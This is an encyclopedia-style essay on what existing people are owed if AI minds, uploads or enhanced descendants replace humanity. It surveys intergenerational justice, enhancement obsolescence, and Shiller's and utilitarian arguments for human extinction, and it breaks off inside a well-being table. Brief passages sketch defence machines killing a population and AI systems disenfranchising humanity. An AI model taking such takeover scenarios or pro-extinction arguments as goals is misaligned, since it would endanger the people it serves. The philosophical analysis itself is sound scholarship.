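# Obligations to Existing People When a Successor Population Replaces Humanity

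## What is replacement by a successor population?

Replacement by a successor population is a change in which beings other than ordinary humans come to hold the place and resources that humanity now holds. The successors could be artificial minds, human minds copied onto computers ("uploads"), or biological descendants so altered by technology that they are a new kind of creature. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether such a change is likely, or whether it would make the world better. A narrower question in moral and political philosophy is what anyone would owe to existing people, meaning the humans alive when a replacement begins or when somebody decides on it. This question remains open even if the change is both likely and good.

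The idea is older than the electronic computer. *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel by Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species over two billion years, some of which design their own replacements. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to real technology in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a human race "swept away by a tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he welcomed the prospect. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky welcomed it too. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answered the title's question with yes, "but they will be our children". Some AI researchers today hold a version of this view, called successionism.

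The line between humanity and a successor is less clear than it looks. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that philosophers who write about threats to "humanity" rarely define the word. Toby Ord wants it to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern, in itself, if *Homo sapiens* evolves into a different species. On definitions this broad, some successors would be a continuation of humanity. Sauchelli asks for a definition that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous AI systems, which is hard to write. The definition matters less for questions about obligation, because a woman whom successors evict from her house has much the same complaint whether or not the new occupants count as human.

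### Four forms of replacement

In violent replacement, somebody or something kills existing people and other beings take their place. For example, machines built to run a country's defences might kill its entire population, then keep the power stations and factories going for their own purposes.

Stapledon's novel contains a less one-sided case. The Fourth Men, a species of enormous artificial brains, spend thousands of years designing the Fifth Men. They limit the new species' lives to about three thousand years so that it will not mistake itself for the final form of life. But the Fourth Men fail to understand their creatures and try to tyrannize them. In the war that follows, the Fourth Men starve or die in explosions, and the Fifth Men lose much of their population. So the makers can start the violence in a replacement, and what they did beforehand may affect how much they can complain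 of.

In displacement, successors outcompete humans for income, land and power without killing them. Suppose artificial workers do every job better and more cheaply than humans. Human wages fall until they no longer cover rent, and people sell their land. After three generations, the successors own nearly everything, and the remaining humans live on whatever the successors choose to give them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy, culture and the state could each gradually drift away from human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any hostile AI, as long as incentives favour AI over people at each step. There may therefore be no single act of displacement for anyone to object to.

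In voluntary dwindling, people live out their lives but have few or no human children while the successor population grows. For example, couples might come to prefer raising artificial children and have an average of one human child per couple. Each human generation would then be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about eight million in ten generations.

In conversion, existing people themselves become the successors, through enhancement or uploading. For example, a sixty-year-old woman gets a mechanical heart, and over the next thirty years surgeons replace her brain, region by region, with faster hardware. Once her neighbours have done the same, machines have replaced the town's human population without anyone moving out.

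If a person survives the operations that upload her mind, she has not been replaced. Whether she survives depends on what a person is, and Sauchelli sets out two rival accounts. Animalism holds that each of us is a human organism, while the psychological approach holds that each of us is a mind or self, which could in principle outlast the organism. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on an article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, relies on something like the psychological approach when it describes a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members survive as part of a new species. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay hostile to Moravec and his allies, argues that a mind with vastly greater memory and speed, new senses and different interests would have little in common with the embodied person it started from, so the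 promised immortality might turn out to be the death of the self. Minsky himself accepted that nobody could exchange a whole brain for another and remain the same person, and he put his hopes in replacing the brain part by part. If animalism is true, an upload that destroys the body kills the person, and a mass upload of this kind would kill everyone who had agreed to it. Philosophers have not settled which account is right, so a person would have to decide whether to upload without knowing whether she would survive.

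These forms can also mix. The story that The New Atlantis attributes to Moravec's camp combines people who turn themselves into machines with people who lose an evolutionary competition against machines, plus a few survivors in something like reservations. Mixing makes consent harder to judge. Someone who uploads because unconverted humans can no longer earn a living has gone through conversion, but under the pressure of displacement, and it would be odd to equate that choice with uploading out of mere curiosity. One scenario fits none of the four forms. Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors as a kind of insurance policy, to take over only if a pandemic or runaway climate change has already wiped out humanity. These successors would take nothing from anybody, and existing people could object mostly that the effort spent creating them might have gone into preventing the catastrophe.

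Each form can be fast or slow. Killing could take a week or continue for centuries. Artificial workers could push people out of the economy in a decade, or so gradually that no generation notices more than a small loss. Conversion could sweep through a population in a year or spread over many lifetimes. Dwindling could take thirty centuries, but it would probably take at least one, because some of today's infants would probably still be alive in a hundred years even if human births stopped tomorrow. Speed matters morally because it determines who bears the change. A ten-year displacement affects people who had planned their careers, savings and families around the old arrangement, whereas most people who live through a three-hundred-year displacement will never have known anything else.

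### The turnover that happens anyway

Almost everyone now alive will be dead within about a century, whatever happens with successors. *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French national demographic institute (INED), gives a world population of 8.3 billion for 2026, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per thousand people. That is roughly 133 million births and 64 million deaths in the year, or about 175,000 deaths a day. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), which is kept up to date from the same UN data, gives 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) expected 4.2 births and 2.0 deaths a second worldwide in January 2025, which comes to nearly the same totals over a year.

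Every generation is eventually succeeded by others, and hardly anyone thinks that children wrong the old by growing up, so succession alone cannot make replacement objectionable. Any objection specific to replacement must concern who the successors are, how existing people leave, or what they lose while they are still here.

Low birth rates are not replacement either. INED puts Europe's fertility at 1.41 children per woman, well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable, and Ritchie and Mathieu report a UN projection in which deaths worldwide eventually exceed births. But a decline in the human population counts as replacement only if a second population is growing in its place. An artificial population might grow very quickly. Minsky, writing about tiny factories rather than thinking beings, calculated that a machine able to copy itself once a week would have a billion copies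 in less than a year. At its present growth rate, humanity needs more than eighty years to double.

### What existing people might claim

Here, a person has a claim to something if others would wrong that person by denying it. Existing people might make six claims against a replacement, and it helps to distinguish them because a replacement could satisfy some and violate others.

1. *That nobody kill them.* This is the least disputed of the six. Violent replacement breaks it by definition, and so does compulsory uploading if uploading turns out to be fatal.
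2. *To keep the means to live.* Displacement is the main threat. The claim could be to a decent minimum or to something like the share of land and income that humans hold now, and in a world that successors have made enormously rich the gap between those two would be vast.
3. *To have children.* A ban on human births would leave every living person's body and savings untouched, and many people would still regard it as among the worst things a government could do to them. The claim is peculiar in that honouring it brings new claimants into the world, who will want food and land as well.
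4. *To have a political say*, both over whether a replacement goes ahead and over the rules afterwards. Chin and colleagues describe a category from the philosophical literature, disenfranchisement, in which AI systems come to play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could suffer that while well fed.
5. *To stay as they are.* People who remain unchanged decline conversion and want to go on living, and having children, as ordinary humans. There would probably be plenty of them. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends talked of needing many centuries. These were informal polls and prove little about numbers, but they make it hard to believe that everybody would convert willingly.
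6. *To have what they built respected*: languages, institutions, works of art, graves, unfinished projects. This claim might outlive the people who hold it, if the dead can have claims at all.

In a generous displacement, successors might pay every human a large pension, let people have as many children as they want and leave the old cities standing, but give humans no vote on anything. This would violate the fourth claim and respect the other five. Voluntary dwindling, if it really is voluntary, could respect the first five claims for every person alive but still leave the sixth in doubt, since there may eventually be no one left who can read the books.

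The claims also bind different parties. Everybody has a duty not to kill, including the successors if they can have duties, but only the humans who start a replacement can have a duty to consult people beforehand. Each claim can conflict with the interests of the successors, who may need the same land.

### Whose good counts?

Ethicists disagree, for reasons that have nothing to do with machines, about whether it would count at all against the losses of existing people if the successors lived much better lives than humans do.

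On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains better lives or more of them, whoever lives them. The two views rarely lead to different conclusions about everyday decisions, because the same people exist whichever option we take. They do when a choice also determines who will exist.

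Suppose a government must choose between two policies, A and B. Each leads to a next generation of 1,000 people, and nobody now alive gains or loses either way. On a scale where any life above zero is worth living, each new person's life will be worth 50 under A and 80 under B. But the policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so the 1,000 people born under A are not the 1,000 who would be born under B. If the government picks A, it does not harm the people who are then born, since their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have existed. Nor does it harm the people who would have been born under B, because they never exist. A therefore appears to be bad for no one, yet most of us think it is the worse choice.

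This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone with an impersonal view would say that B is better by 30 a life, or 30,000 in all, while someone with a strict person-affecting view has to say that neither policy is better. A worse implication of the strict view is that there is no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable, and many who are drawn to the view add a special rule against creating such people.

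The example becomes a dispute about replacement if policy B also reduces the well-being of each of 1,000 existing people by 10 units. On the person-affecting view, B is now clearly worse, because existing people lose 10,000 units in total and the better lives of future people don't count. If we add up well-being impersonally, B is still ahead by 20,000 units. Successors are mostly beings who will exist only if somebody decides to create them, so their happiness is the kind of good on which the two views disagree.

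Neither view alone determines what anyone may do. A person can believe that a world of happier successors would be impersonally better, and also that existing people have rights no one may violate to bring it about. With conversion, what counts on a person-affecting view depends on whether people survive the change. If they do, the lives worth 80 belong to existing people, and the full gain can count even on a strict person-affecting view. If they do not, the gain goes to new people, and only the loss of everyone who converted counts on that view.

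## How does replacement differ from one generation following another?

Philosophers have worked out in some detail what one human generation and the next owe each other when the first hands the world on to the second. Their accounts give a standard for judging which parts of a replacement would be new.

### What the living owe to later people

The philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of duties to future people in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. They know they all belong to the same generation but not which one, so they cannot tell whether they inherited a rich country or a ruined one. In the later version of his argument, they must pick a rate of saving that they would also want every earlier generation to have followed. Saving nothing looks unwise because they may live late in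 history, but so does saving almost everything, since they may live early.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two stages of Rawls's "just savings principle". While a society is still building just institutions, each generation must save enough to help establish them. Once the institutions are secure, justice requires no further saving. People need only maintain them and, Rawls adds, leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received. So people in such a society have no duty of justice to make later people richer than themselves, and the principle could not justify making them give up their homes for a superior kind of being.

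According to a set of university teaching notes, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, the British political philosopher Brian Barry thought we should pass on the opportunity to live a good life by one's own idea of what that is. He rejected the satisfaction of preferences as the standard because future people might learn to be content with plastic trees and electronic birdsong. Nobody is responsible for the physical condition of the planet they inherit, he argued, so it would be unjust to leave it worse than we found it. But Barry does hold later people responsible for their own numbers. We owe them an opportunity equal to ours on the assumption that there will be no more of them than there are of us, and we need not impoverish ourselves so that a much larger population can survive. Barry was thinking of human families, but if the same condition applies to successors,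 it would matter a great deal for a population that could copy itself every week.

Barry also applies equal rights only to people who are alive at the same time. We can reasonably call it unjust that women a century ago had fewer rights than the men of their time, but it would be absurd to call it unjust that they had fewer rights than women have now. During a replacement, humans and successors might live side by side for decades. If the successors could vote and the humans could not, the inequality would be between contemporaries, so we could not excuse it as we excuse differences between centuries.

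### What the young owe the old

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, analyses the idea that generations owe each other something in return for what they have received. On the "descending" version, because the current generation inherited capital from the previous one, it must pass on at least as much to the next. Capital here includes technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment. The rule is like the notice in an unstaffed mountain hut that asks hikers to leave the place as clean as they found it. On the "ascending" version, workers support retired people because those people once supported the previous generation of retirees. Pay-as-you-go pensions work this way, with this year's contributions funding this year's pensions. Two generations can also exchange benefits directly, as when parents bring up a daughter who later looks after them.

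Retirees who live on private savings still depend on younger people, though they may feel that they are living off their own past work. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, points out that their savings are only entries in a ledger, not stored goods, and that younger people must produce the food and nursing they buy. Younger people could cheat them, for example by letting hyperinflation destroy the value of their savings. In *Pension design and the failed economics of squirrels* (2021), the economist Nicholas Barr also starts from the fact that younger workers have to produce most of what pensioners consume. Heath estimates that many people in developed countries give up about 20% of their earnings while they work and then live for another 18 years or so without working. They are relying on the cooperation of people who, in many cases, were not yet born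 when the saving began.

Philosophers dispute whether these duties can rest on reciprocity. Gosseries considers the objection that a gift nobody asked for does not oblige the recipient to give anything back. He replies that someone who enjoys the sacrifices of all earlier generations and passes nothing on is like a passenger without a ticket. He is less comfortable with the case of a person born with several severe disabilities, who will contribute less to society than she receives. Many of us think that justice requires us to care for her regardless of what she can return. This seems right, and it bears on humans who can no longer produce anything that successors want. If their inability to produce does not cancel what others owe them, successors would need some other reason for owing them nothing.

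### Power over people who are still alive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permanent asymmetry of power between living people and remote future people. We can use up their resources and influence what they want. We also determine whether they exist, how many there are and who they are. They can do nothing to us, except perhaps damage projects we cared about when we were alive. Capable successors could reverse this relation, because they might have power over humans who are still alive.

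Something similar already happens to people who live long enough. A ninety-year-old man in a care home is in the power of staff who were not born when he was fifty. *Why we need future generations* goes further, arguing that living people already depend on generations to come, because without them the economy could not stay oriented towards the future and preserve its capital.

Colonised peoples have experienced a much harsher reversal. In Australia and North America, newcomers took control of land from inhabitants who were often young and strong and had never agreed to hand anything over. So there is precedent for people in their prime falling under the power of those who replace them.

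Successors' power over humans might be unprecedented in that nobody could ever undo it. Power relations among contemporaries usually shift over time. Most European colonies in Africa and Asia, for example, became independent within a few decades of 1945, partly because colonised people could learn anything their rulers knew. Learning would not close the gap if successors had an advantage because their minds worked in ways that no human mind could match. An advantage that no human effort could ever overcome looks different in kind from the one colonisers had, while one that humans could eventually overcome would differ only in degree.

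Before successors exist, the people who make them have more power over them than any parent has over a child. They might choose whether to create successors, how many to create and what those successors will want, whereas no colonised people ever had the chance to design its colonisers. Existing people could therefore go from holding nearly all the power to holding almost none, perhaps within one lifetime.

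### Upbringing, needs and lifespan

Human children depend for many years on the people they will succeed. By the time they are strong enough to neglect their parents, they speak their parents' language and usually feel some affection for them. Heath notes that families have relied on this natural sympathy and reinforced it by teaching children that they ought to honour and support their parents. Successors might instead begin their existence fully formed, without anyone having raised them.

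A new generation usually grows up among the people it succeeds, while a successor population might not, but this is a difference of degree. Colonial settlers were not the children of the people they displaced either, and some artificial successors might have a human upbringing if couples raised them as their own children. Growing up among the people one succeeds makes decent treatment more likely, but it isn't necessary. A nurse who grew up in Manila and now works in Manchester looks after patients who paid nothing towards her schooling, and her taxes help to fund strangers' pensions.

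It is harder to find a historical case in which the newcomers had different basic needs. Young people maintain reservoirs and hospitals partly because they use them too. Barry's list of vital needs, which includes clean drinking water, housing and health care, would suit any human population. Settlers often wanted to put sheep on land where other people hunted, but both groups needed drinkable water. Machines might need electricity and metals instead, and could let the air become unbreathable without losing anything they cared about. Such a successor population would differ in kind from any human newcomers. This could endanger humans, but it could also help them, because beings that were happy in deserts or in orbit would compete with them for farmland much less than an equal number of human newcomers would.

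Lifespan matters because pensions depend on turnover. A thirty-year-old who pays for other people's retirement expects to grow old herself, so she has a selfish reason to keep the custom alive. A successor that never aged would have no such reason, and it would never give up its job or its land. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár 2024) uses a simple model to show how this kind of cooperation can break down even among humans. Longer lives alone would be a difference of degree, since pension systems have coped, with some strain, as people have come to live longer, but a being with no old age to provide for would not need such a system at all.

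### The end of a whole way of life

Every generation drops some of its grandparents' customs, but normally enough survives for the grandparents to recognise the world around them. Replacement by a successor population might leave existing people with nothing familiar.

A person can outlive everyone with whom he could speak his first language, and being replaced by a successor population might be no worse for him. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, died in Turkey in 1992. The loss of Ubykh involved both force and choice. The Russian army drove the Ubykh from their homeland in the 1860s, but over the following generations their descendants took up other languages without anyone having to forbid each family to speak Ubykh to its children.

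For the individual, then, the difference may be one of degree or may not exist. But the scale of the loss does differ. After Ubykh died out, other humans could still study recordings of it, and the descendants of its speakers had another human culture to join. If every human way of life ended, no human would remain to do either. Whether this would be a further loss, beyond the loss of each culture, depends on whether humanity matters in some way that its separate cultures do not.

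The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that living people presumably do not violate the rights of future people by failing to maintain valuable parts of their own way of life. This leaves open what others owe to people who still live that way. For example, villagers may have no duty to preserve their dialect for future generations but still have every right to object if someone closes their school.

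### Obsolete in one's prime

People expect younger people to overtake them eventually, but being overtaken at thirty-five is worse. Replacement would have a precedent in this respect too. Many of England's handloom weavers were skilled and healthy when competition from power looms cut their earnings by more than half in the early nineteenth century. But a weaver could at least hope to learn another trade, and his children could start in a different one, while people replaced by a successor population might have neither option.

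Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, describes a form of obsolescence that retraining could not fix. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that scientists learn to enhance people by editing embryos' genes and that their methods improve every year. *Human Enhancement* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual sense of "enhancement" as a biomedical change that improves people beyond what health requires. Large improvements would probably have to begin in the embryo, so nobody could update the edits they were born with. Children conceived in 2035 would be significantly better endowed than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better still. Every enhanced person would eventually become "yesterday's child". People without any enhancement would also become obsolete, even if only a few parents used the technology.

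How well older people can compete with newcomers depends on how fast the edits improve. If each year's edits made people 3% more capable at some kind of work than the previous year's, a forty-five-year-old woman would compete with twenty-year-olds about twice as capable as she was at their age. If the edits improved by only 0.2% a year, the newcomers would be about 5% more capable, and her experience might easily make up for it.

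Sparrow considers the objection that age already does this to everyone. He answers that ageing is natural and universal, and slow enough that older people have the same mental and physical capacities as younger ones for much of their lives. Outdated skills are a closer parallel, but he argues that people can retrain, that someone with outdated skills is still up to date in the rest of life, and that we think of skills as less a part of a person than genes.

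Sparrow expects obsolescence to do social damage. Employers would want each cohort for a few years and then prefer the next, so income and status would decline over a lifetime. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" in an earlier article, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015). Parents would find that by their own standards their child was inferior to children born later. Sparrow's deepest worry is that a society which improved its children in yearly versions would come to understand human beings as manufactured things, since obsolescence normally happens to products.

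He takes this last idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who feared that genetic enhancement would blur the line between being born and being made. According to *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, Habermas's point is that merely knowing somebody had chosen her genes could change how a person relates to herself, regardless of how far genes fix her character.

The replies begin with Sparrow's assumption that genetic progress will be fast. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) argues that it would almost certainly be slow, because thousands of genetic interactions influence traits such as intelligence, and scientists would have to wait for edited children to grow up before they knew whether an edit had worked. Many edits would also involve a trade-off. For example, the gene that the scientist He Jiankui tried to alter in two Chinese babies, to protect them against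 HIV, may also affect susceptibility to West Nile virus. With slow progress and mixed results, nobody could rank one year's children neatly above another's. Sparrow also doubts that progress will be fast, but he says he grants the assumption because people who want the ethics of enhancement settled now have to make it.

In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours enhancement, supposes that progress is rapid and argues that the harm comes mostly from how people react, which they could change. People with Huntington's disease may have only 40 or 50 good years, but nobody calls them obsolete. He agrees with two other commentators, Riddle and Butler, that a trait can be obsolete for some purpose but a person cannot, because people do not exist to serve a purpose. He also thinks it would be wrong to hold everyone back. If his parents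 could have given him 160 years of life, he would be furious to learn that a government had limited him to 80 because later children might have had 320.

Savulescu's other argument relies on the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple conceive Jonny now and edit his genes so that he will live 160 years. If they had waited ten years, they would have used a different egg and sperm and had Wilma, who would have lived 320. Jonny cannot complain that they did not wait, because he would not have existed if they had. He could complain if they had frozen the embryo he came from and could have edited it later, so Savulescu suggests a law against freezing embryos for long periods.

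This seems to answer the complaint Jonny might make to his parents. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint he might make when Wilma's generation takes his job, since he exists by then and is worse off than he would have been without the competition. The point that persons are not products doesn't help him either, because an employer can respect him as a person and still hire Wilma. Savulescu proposes to address that problem through policy, such as distributing enhancements fairly and treating people as equals whatever their abilities. This might succeed, but Jonny's position would then depend on laws and customs that the more capable cohorts would increasingly control.

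Sparrow accepts that slow improvement might feel much like ordinary ageing and changing skills, so being outclassed is largely a matter of degree. Being unable to catch up is closer to a difference of kind, and how many people it affects depends on the technology. Sparrow notes that people could replace or update enhancements other than gene editing. Someone who had converted to replaceable hardware might keep up for centuries, while a gene-edited neighbour slowly fell behind and an unenhanced one fell behind faster.

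The table sets these departures from ordinary succession against the four forms of replacement.

| Departure from ordinary succession | Violent replacement | Displacement | Voluntary dwindling | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers have power over people in their prime | Yes, in its most extreme form | Yes, through markets and property first | Not at first, though the last humans may depend on successors for care | Mainly over people who remain unchanged |
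| Newcomers did not grow up among those they succeed | Possible, though humans may have made the killers | Likely once successors build one another | Not if humans raise them as children | No, since the successors began as humans |
| Newcomers have different needs or lifespans | Likely if they are machines, less so if they are biological | Likely for artificial successors, who may outbid humans for land and energy | Likely, and the last humans may have no younger humans to support them | Yes after uploading, partly after biological enhancement |
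| A whole way of life ends | Yes, and perhaps suddenly | Possible over generations, though enclaves may survive | Yes if the human population finally dies out | Depends on what converts keep and how many people remain unchanged |
| People are outclassed in their prime | Not necessarily, since killing may take only weapons | Yes, at least in economic competition | Possible but not required | Yes for people who remain unchanged, and for converts who cannot update |

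## Could better lives for successors justify replacing the people who exist?

Someone could accept that existing people would lose their jobs, influence and way of life in a replacement, and still favour it because the successors would live much better than humans do. A peaceful version, in which nobody dies early, has serious defenders. Philosophers discuss the violent version mostly as an objection to utilitarianism, which appears to permit killing everyone if happier beings take over.

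### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller makes two assumptions about such beings without trying to prove them.

The first is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. Shiller admits that consciousness is the most controversial part. He suggests in a footnote that if the firing of neurons controls everything we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, then a machine with the right structure would act just as we do, and we would have reason to think it felt something too.

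The second assumption is that it will be fairly easy to create successors without our worst traits. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and their well-being was incidental. So our joints ache and our minds slow down before we die, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to each other over irrelevant differences. Shiller sees no reason why intelligent beings must be like this. Artificial creatures could be wise, loyal and good-humoured, and might never fall ill.

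Shiller then needs a moral principle connecting these possibilities to what we should do. He begins with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which few people would deny. It forbids us to improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us, even if our choice affects who those future people will be. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain, even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision. From there he moves to the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make the lives of future generations much better whenever we would have to give up comparatively little, even if doing so changes who will exist.

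Many people would accept the ban on harming and reject the duty to benefit, but Shiller argues that the line between them is hard to draw. He is highly suspicious of the view that actively making lives worse is more serious than merely allowing them to be worse. He thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions.

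One could also say that we must not lower anyone's well-being but needn't raise it. The non-identity problem makes this difficult, because the government in the earlier example would lower nobody's well-being by choosing the generation with lives worth 50 over the one with lives worth 80. A rule against lowering well-being can then only mean a rule against choosing the lower overall level, which is the same as a rule for choosing the higher one. Defining "lower" as lower than the path history was already on doesn't help much, because that path depends on what we choose.

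Shiller also argues that almost any policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm there. If future harms counted against a policy but future benefits never counted for it, we might be unable to justify policies that were good on the whole.

These arguments make it hard to ignore benefits to future people, but they don't rule out a limit on how much we owe. The climate example is persuasive partly because it brings to mind floods and hunger. Someone could believe that we must not leave later people below a decent standard of life, but deny that we must raise them as far above it as we can. Rawls held a similar view. He thought that a society with secure just institutions has no duty to make its descendants richer. One difficulty for this position is that if 50 and 80 are both decent lives, and neither choice requires a sacrifice from anyone, most of us still think the government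 should choose 80. So the dispute is probably about how much existing people must give up for such a gain.

### From better children to the end of humanity

Shiller compares his principle with "procreative beneficence", which Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001 for parents who can choose among possible children. Savulescu thinks they should select the child they expect to have the best life, or one at least as good as the others'. He had medical choices in mind, such as avoiding traits that would make a child's life go badly. Shiller sees no reason to limit the principle to such choices. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, a couple who follow the principle should apparently have the artificial child. He considers it morally irrelevant that the child would be silicon.

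A defender of Savulescu could resist the extension by saying that the principle ranks the children a couple could have, and that a manufactured mind isn't one of them. That claim might be hard to maintain about a mind the couple had commissioned and raised for eighteen years. Shiller doesn't rest his case on Savulescu's principle anyway, because he thinks the strongest reasons come from all later generations, not just the next one. If we could start a utopia that lasted indefinitely, its advantages would keep accumulating.

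The last premise is about resources. Shiller expects that land, energy, raw materials and effort, which are all finite, would do more good if we spent them on artificial creatures. He concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race to free those resources for them. This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He thinks a stronger thesis, that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, is about equally plausible. That would also end the suffering of wild animals.

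Shiller's argument for creating happy artificial beings supports human extinction only with the premise about resources, that every human family occupies land or uses energy that could support better lives. Suppose a farm that feeds one family could instead hold enough solar panels to run a hundred happy artificial people. Keeping the farm for the family would then prevent those hundred lives. But if artificial people could live in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful, they would need the farm much less. The case for extinction therefore weakens as the room for both populations grows.

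Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He says his proposal does not justify forcing the change on existing people and does not involve anyone's suicide. Humanity could end by generational replacement, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. People would have to be able to go through the process in relative comfort. He thinks the last humans need not feel lonely or despairing, since they would have each other and their artificial children for company. Nobody would stop people from having biological children, and a right to reproductive autonomy might give them the final say. He also allows that a few small human communities could continue.

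He also leaves open how strong the moral reason is. Perhaps we would do nothing wrong if we declined to replace ourselves. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

### Three objections, and three ways to resist

One of three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection makes lives better, because achievements mean more when we might have failed. He agrees that a life without obstacles could be meaningless, but he finds it very unlikely that we happen to have the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that being solvent will mean more to them later. And if some imperfections are valuable, designers could include them by creating beings who gamble, or who keep failing at love because of their own insecurities.

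Another objection is that we could use medicine and genetics to perfect humans instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't designed for easy repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. This is a fair answer if the improved humans are still biological, but it is weaker against uploading, because an uploaded person needs no farmland. If existing people could survive uploading, they might enjoy the excellent lives themselves, and most of the gains Shiller describes would be available without replacing anyone who wanted to be uploaded.

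The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that humans have been very bad for the diversity of other species. Shiller also argues that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to increase variety, and that if the species does have value in itself, a token number of humans would be enough to preserve it.

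Shiller acknowledges that a reader could take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he identifies three places where a sceptic might do so.

1. *Artificial minds are impossible, or we could never know that we had made one.* He calls this very reasonable, especially the part about knowing. But it leaves the moral question unanswered, and anyone who relies on it would have to reconsider if science came to understand minds better.
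2. *Humans have some value that nothing could replace.* He cannot see what it would be, apart from being natural, and he thinks it arbitrary to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, do resist at this point, since they hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. So does the essay *Why I am not a successionist*, whose author prefers a future with our actual descendants even if it contains less total good.
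3. *We owe future generations very little.* He calls this an extreme view with few adherents.

The third point leaves more room for disagreement than Shiller suggests. Someone can believe that we owe future people clean rivers, stable institutions and a tenth of our income, but not our children's place in the world. That view isn't extreme, and most people probably hold it.

### How low is a low cost?

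The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the cost to ourselves is "comparatively low". How strong a claim this gives existing people depends on what we compare the cost with.

The condition protects hardly anybody if we measure the harm to existing people against the benefit to their successors. If the successors would live a trillion excellent lives, the early deaths of eight billion people are a small harm by comparison, and a smaller one the longer the utopia lasts. The condition protects people a great deal if we judge the harm by what it means to those who suffer it. They would then have to be allowed to keep their lives, their homes and most of what matters to them, however wonderful the future might be. Shiller's requirement of relative comfort fits this second reading much better.

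On this protective reading, though, something other than the good of future generations limits what we may do for them, and Shiller doesn't explain what it is. His principle covers only cases where the sacrifice is small, so it doesn't imply that replacement would be wrong when the sacrifice is large. He separately rules out force but gives no argument for doing so. He does mention a right to reproductive autonomy, which might explain why nobody may forbid human births. So he respects the claims of existing people in practice but would need a further principle to show that they have those claims.

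He may also overlook some losses. He considers anguish, despair and loneliness, and offers the company of artificial children as a remedy. But a woman who had always hoped for human grandchildren might enjoy that company and still think she had given up a great deal. If so, she would lose much more than people who didn't mind, even though nobody had physically harmed her.

### Killing everyone to raise the total

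Total utilitarianism has no built-in limit on what existing people must give up. It holds that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce more total well-being. In 1984, the American philosopher Dale Jamieson described one consequence, which he called "the Replacement Argument". A utilitarian seemingly cannot object if someone painlessly kills everyone now alive, provided that equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Jamieson gave this as one of the reasons many philosophers had rejected the theory.

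Knutsson (2017), in *The World Destruction Argument*, observes that academic writers have hardly mentioned Jamieson's argument since then. They often cite a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. The objection is that this theory seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone so that nobody suffers again. Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, wants to show that ordinary utilitarians can't use this objection against it, because their own theory is at least as vulnerable.

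Knutsson imagines a case he calls "Suboptimal Earth", in which one person has the power to wipe out humanity, or every creature on the planet that can feel, and to put genetically modified beings, brains in vats or conscious machines in their place. This would increase total future well-being, though possibly only slightly. Total utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

Suppose Earth has room for eight billion people at a time, human or artificial, for the next thousand years. Each human enjoys 5 units of well-being a year, and each successor would enjoy 6. If somebody killed everyone, Earth would be empty for the years it took to build the successors. If the replacement were voluntary and lasted a century, well-being during that century would average 5.5 units per person a year.

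| Option | Well-being per place over 1,000 years | Total for 8 billion places |
|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 40 trillion |
| Kill everyone, successors ready after 10 years | 990 × 6 = 5,940 | 47.52 trillion |
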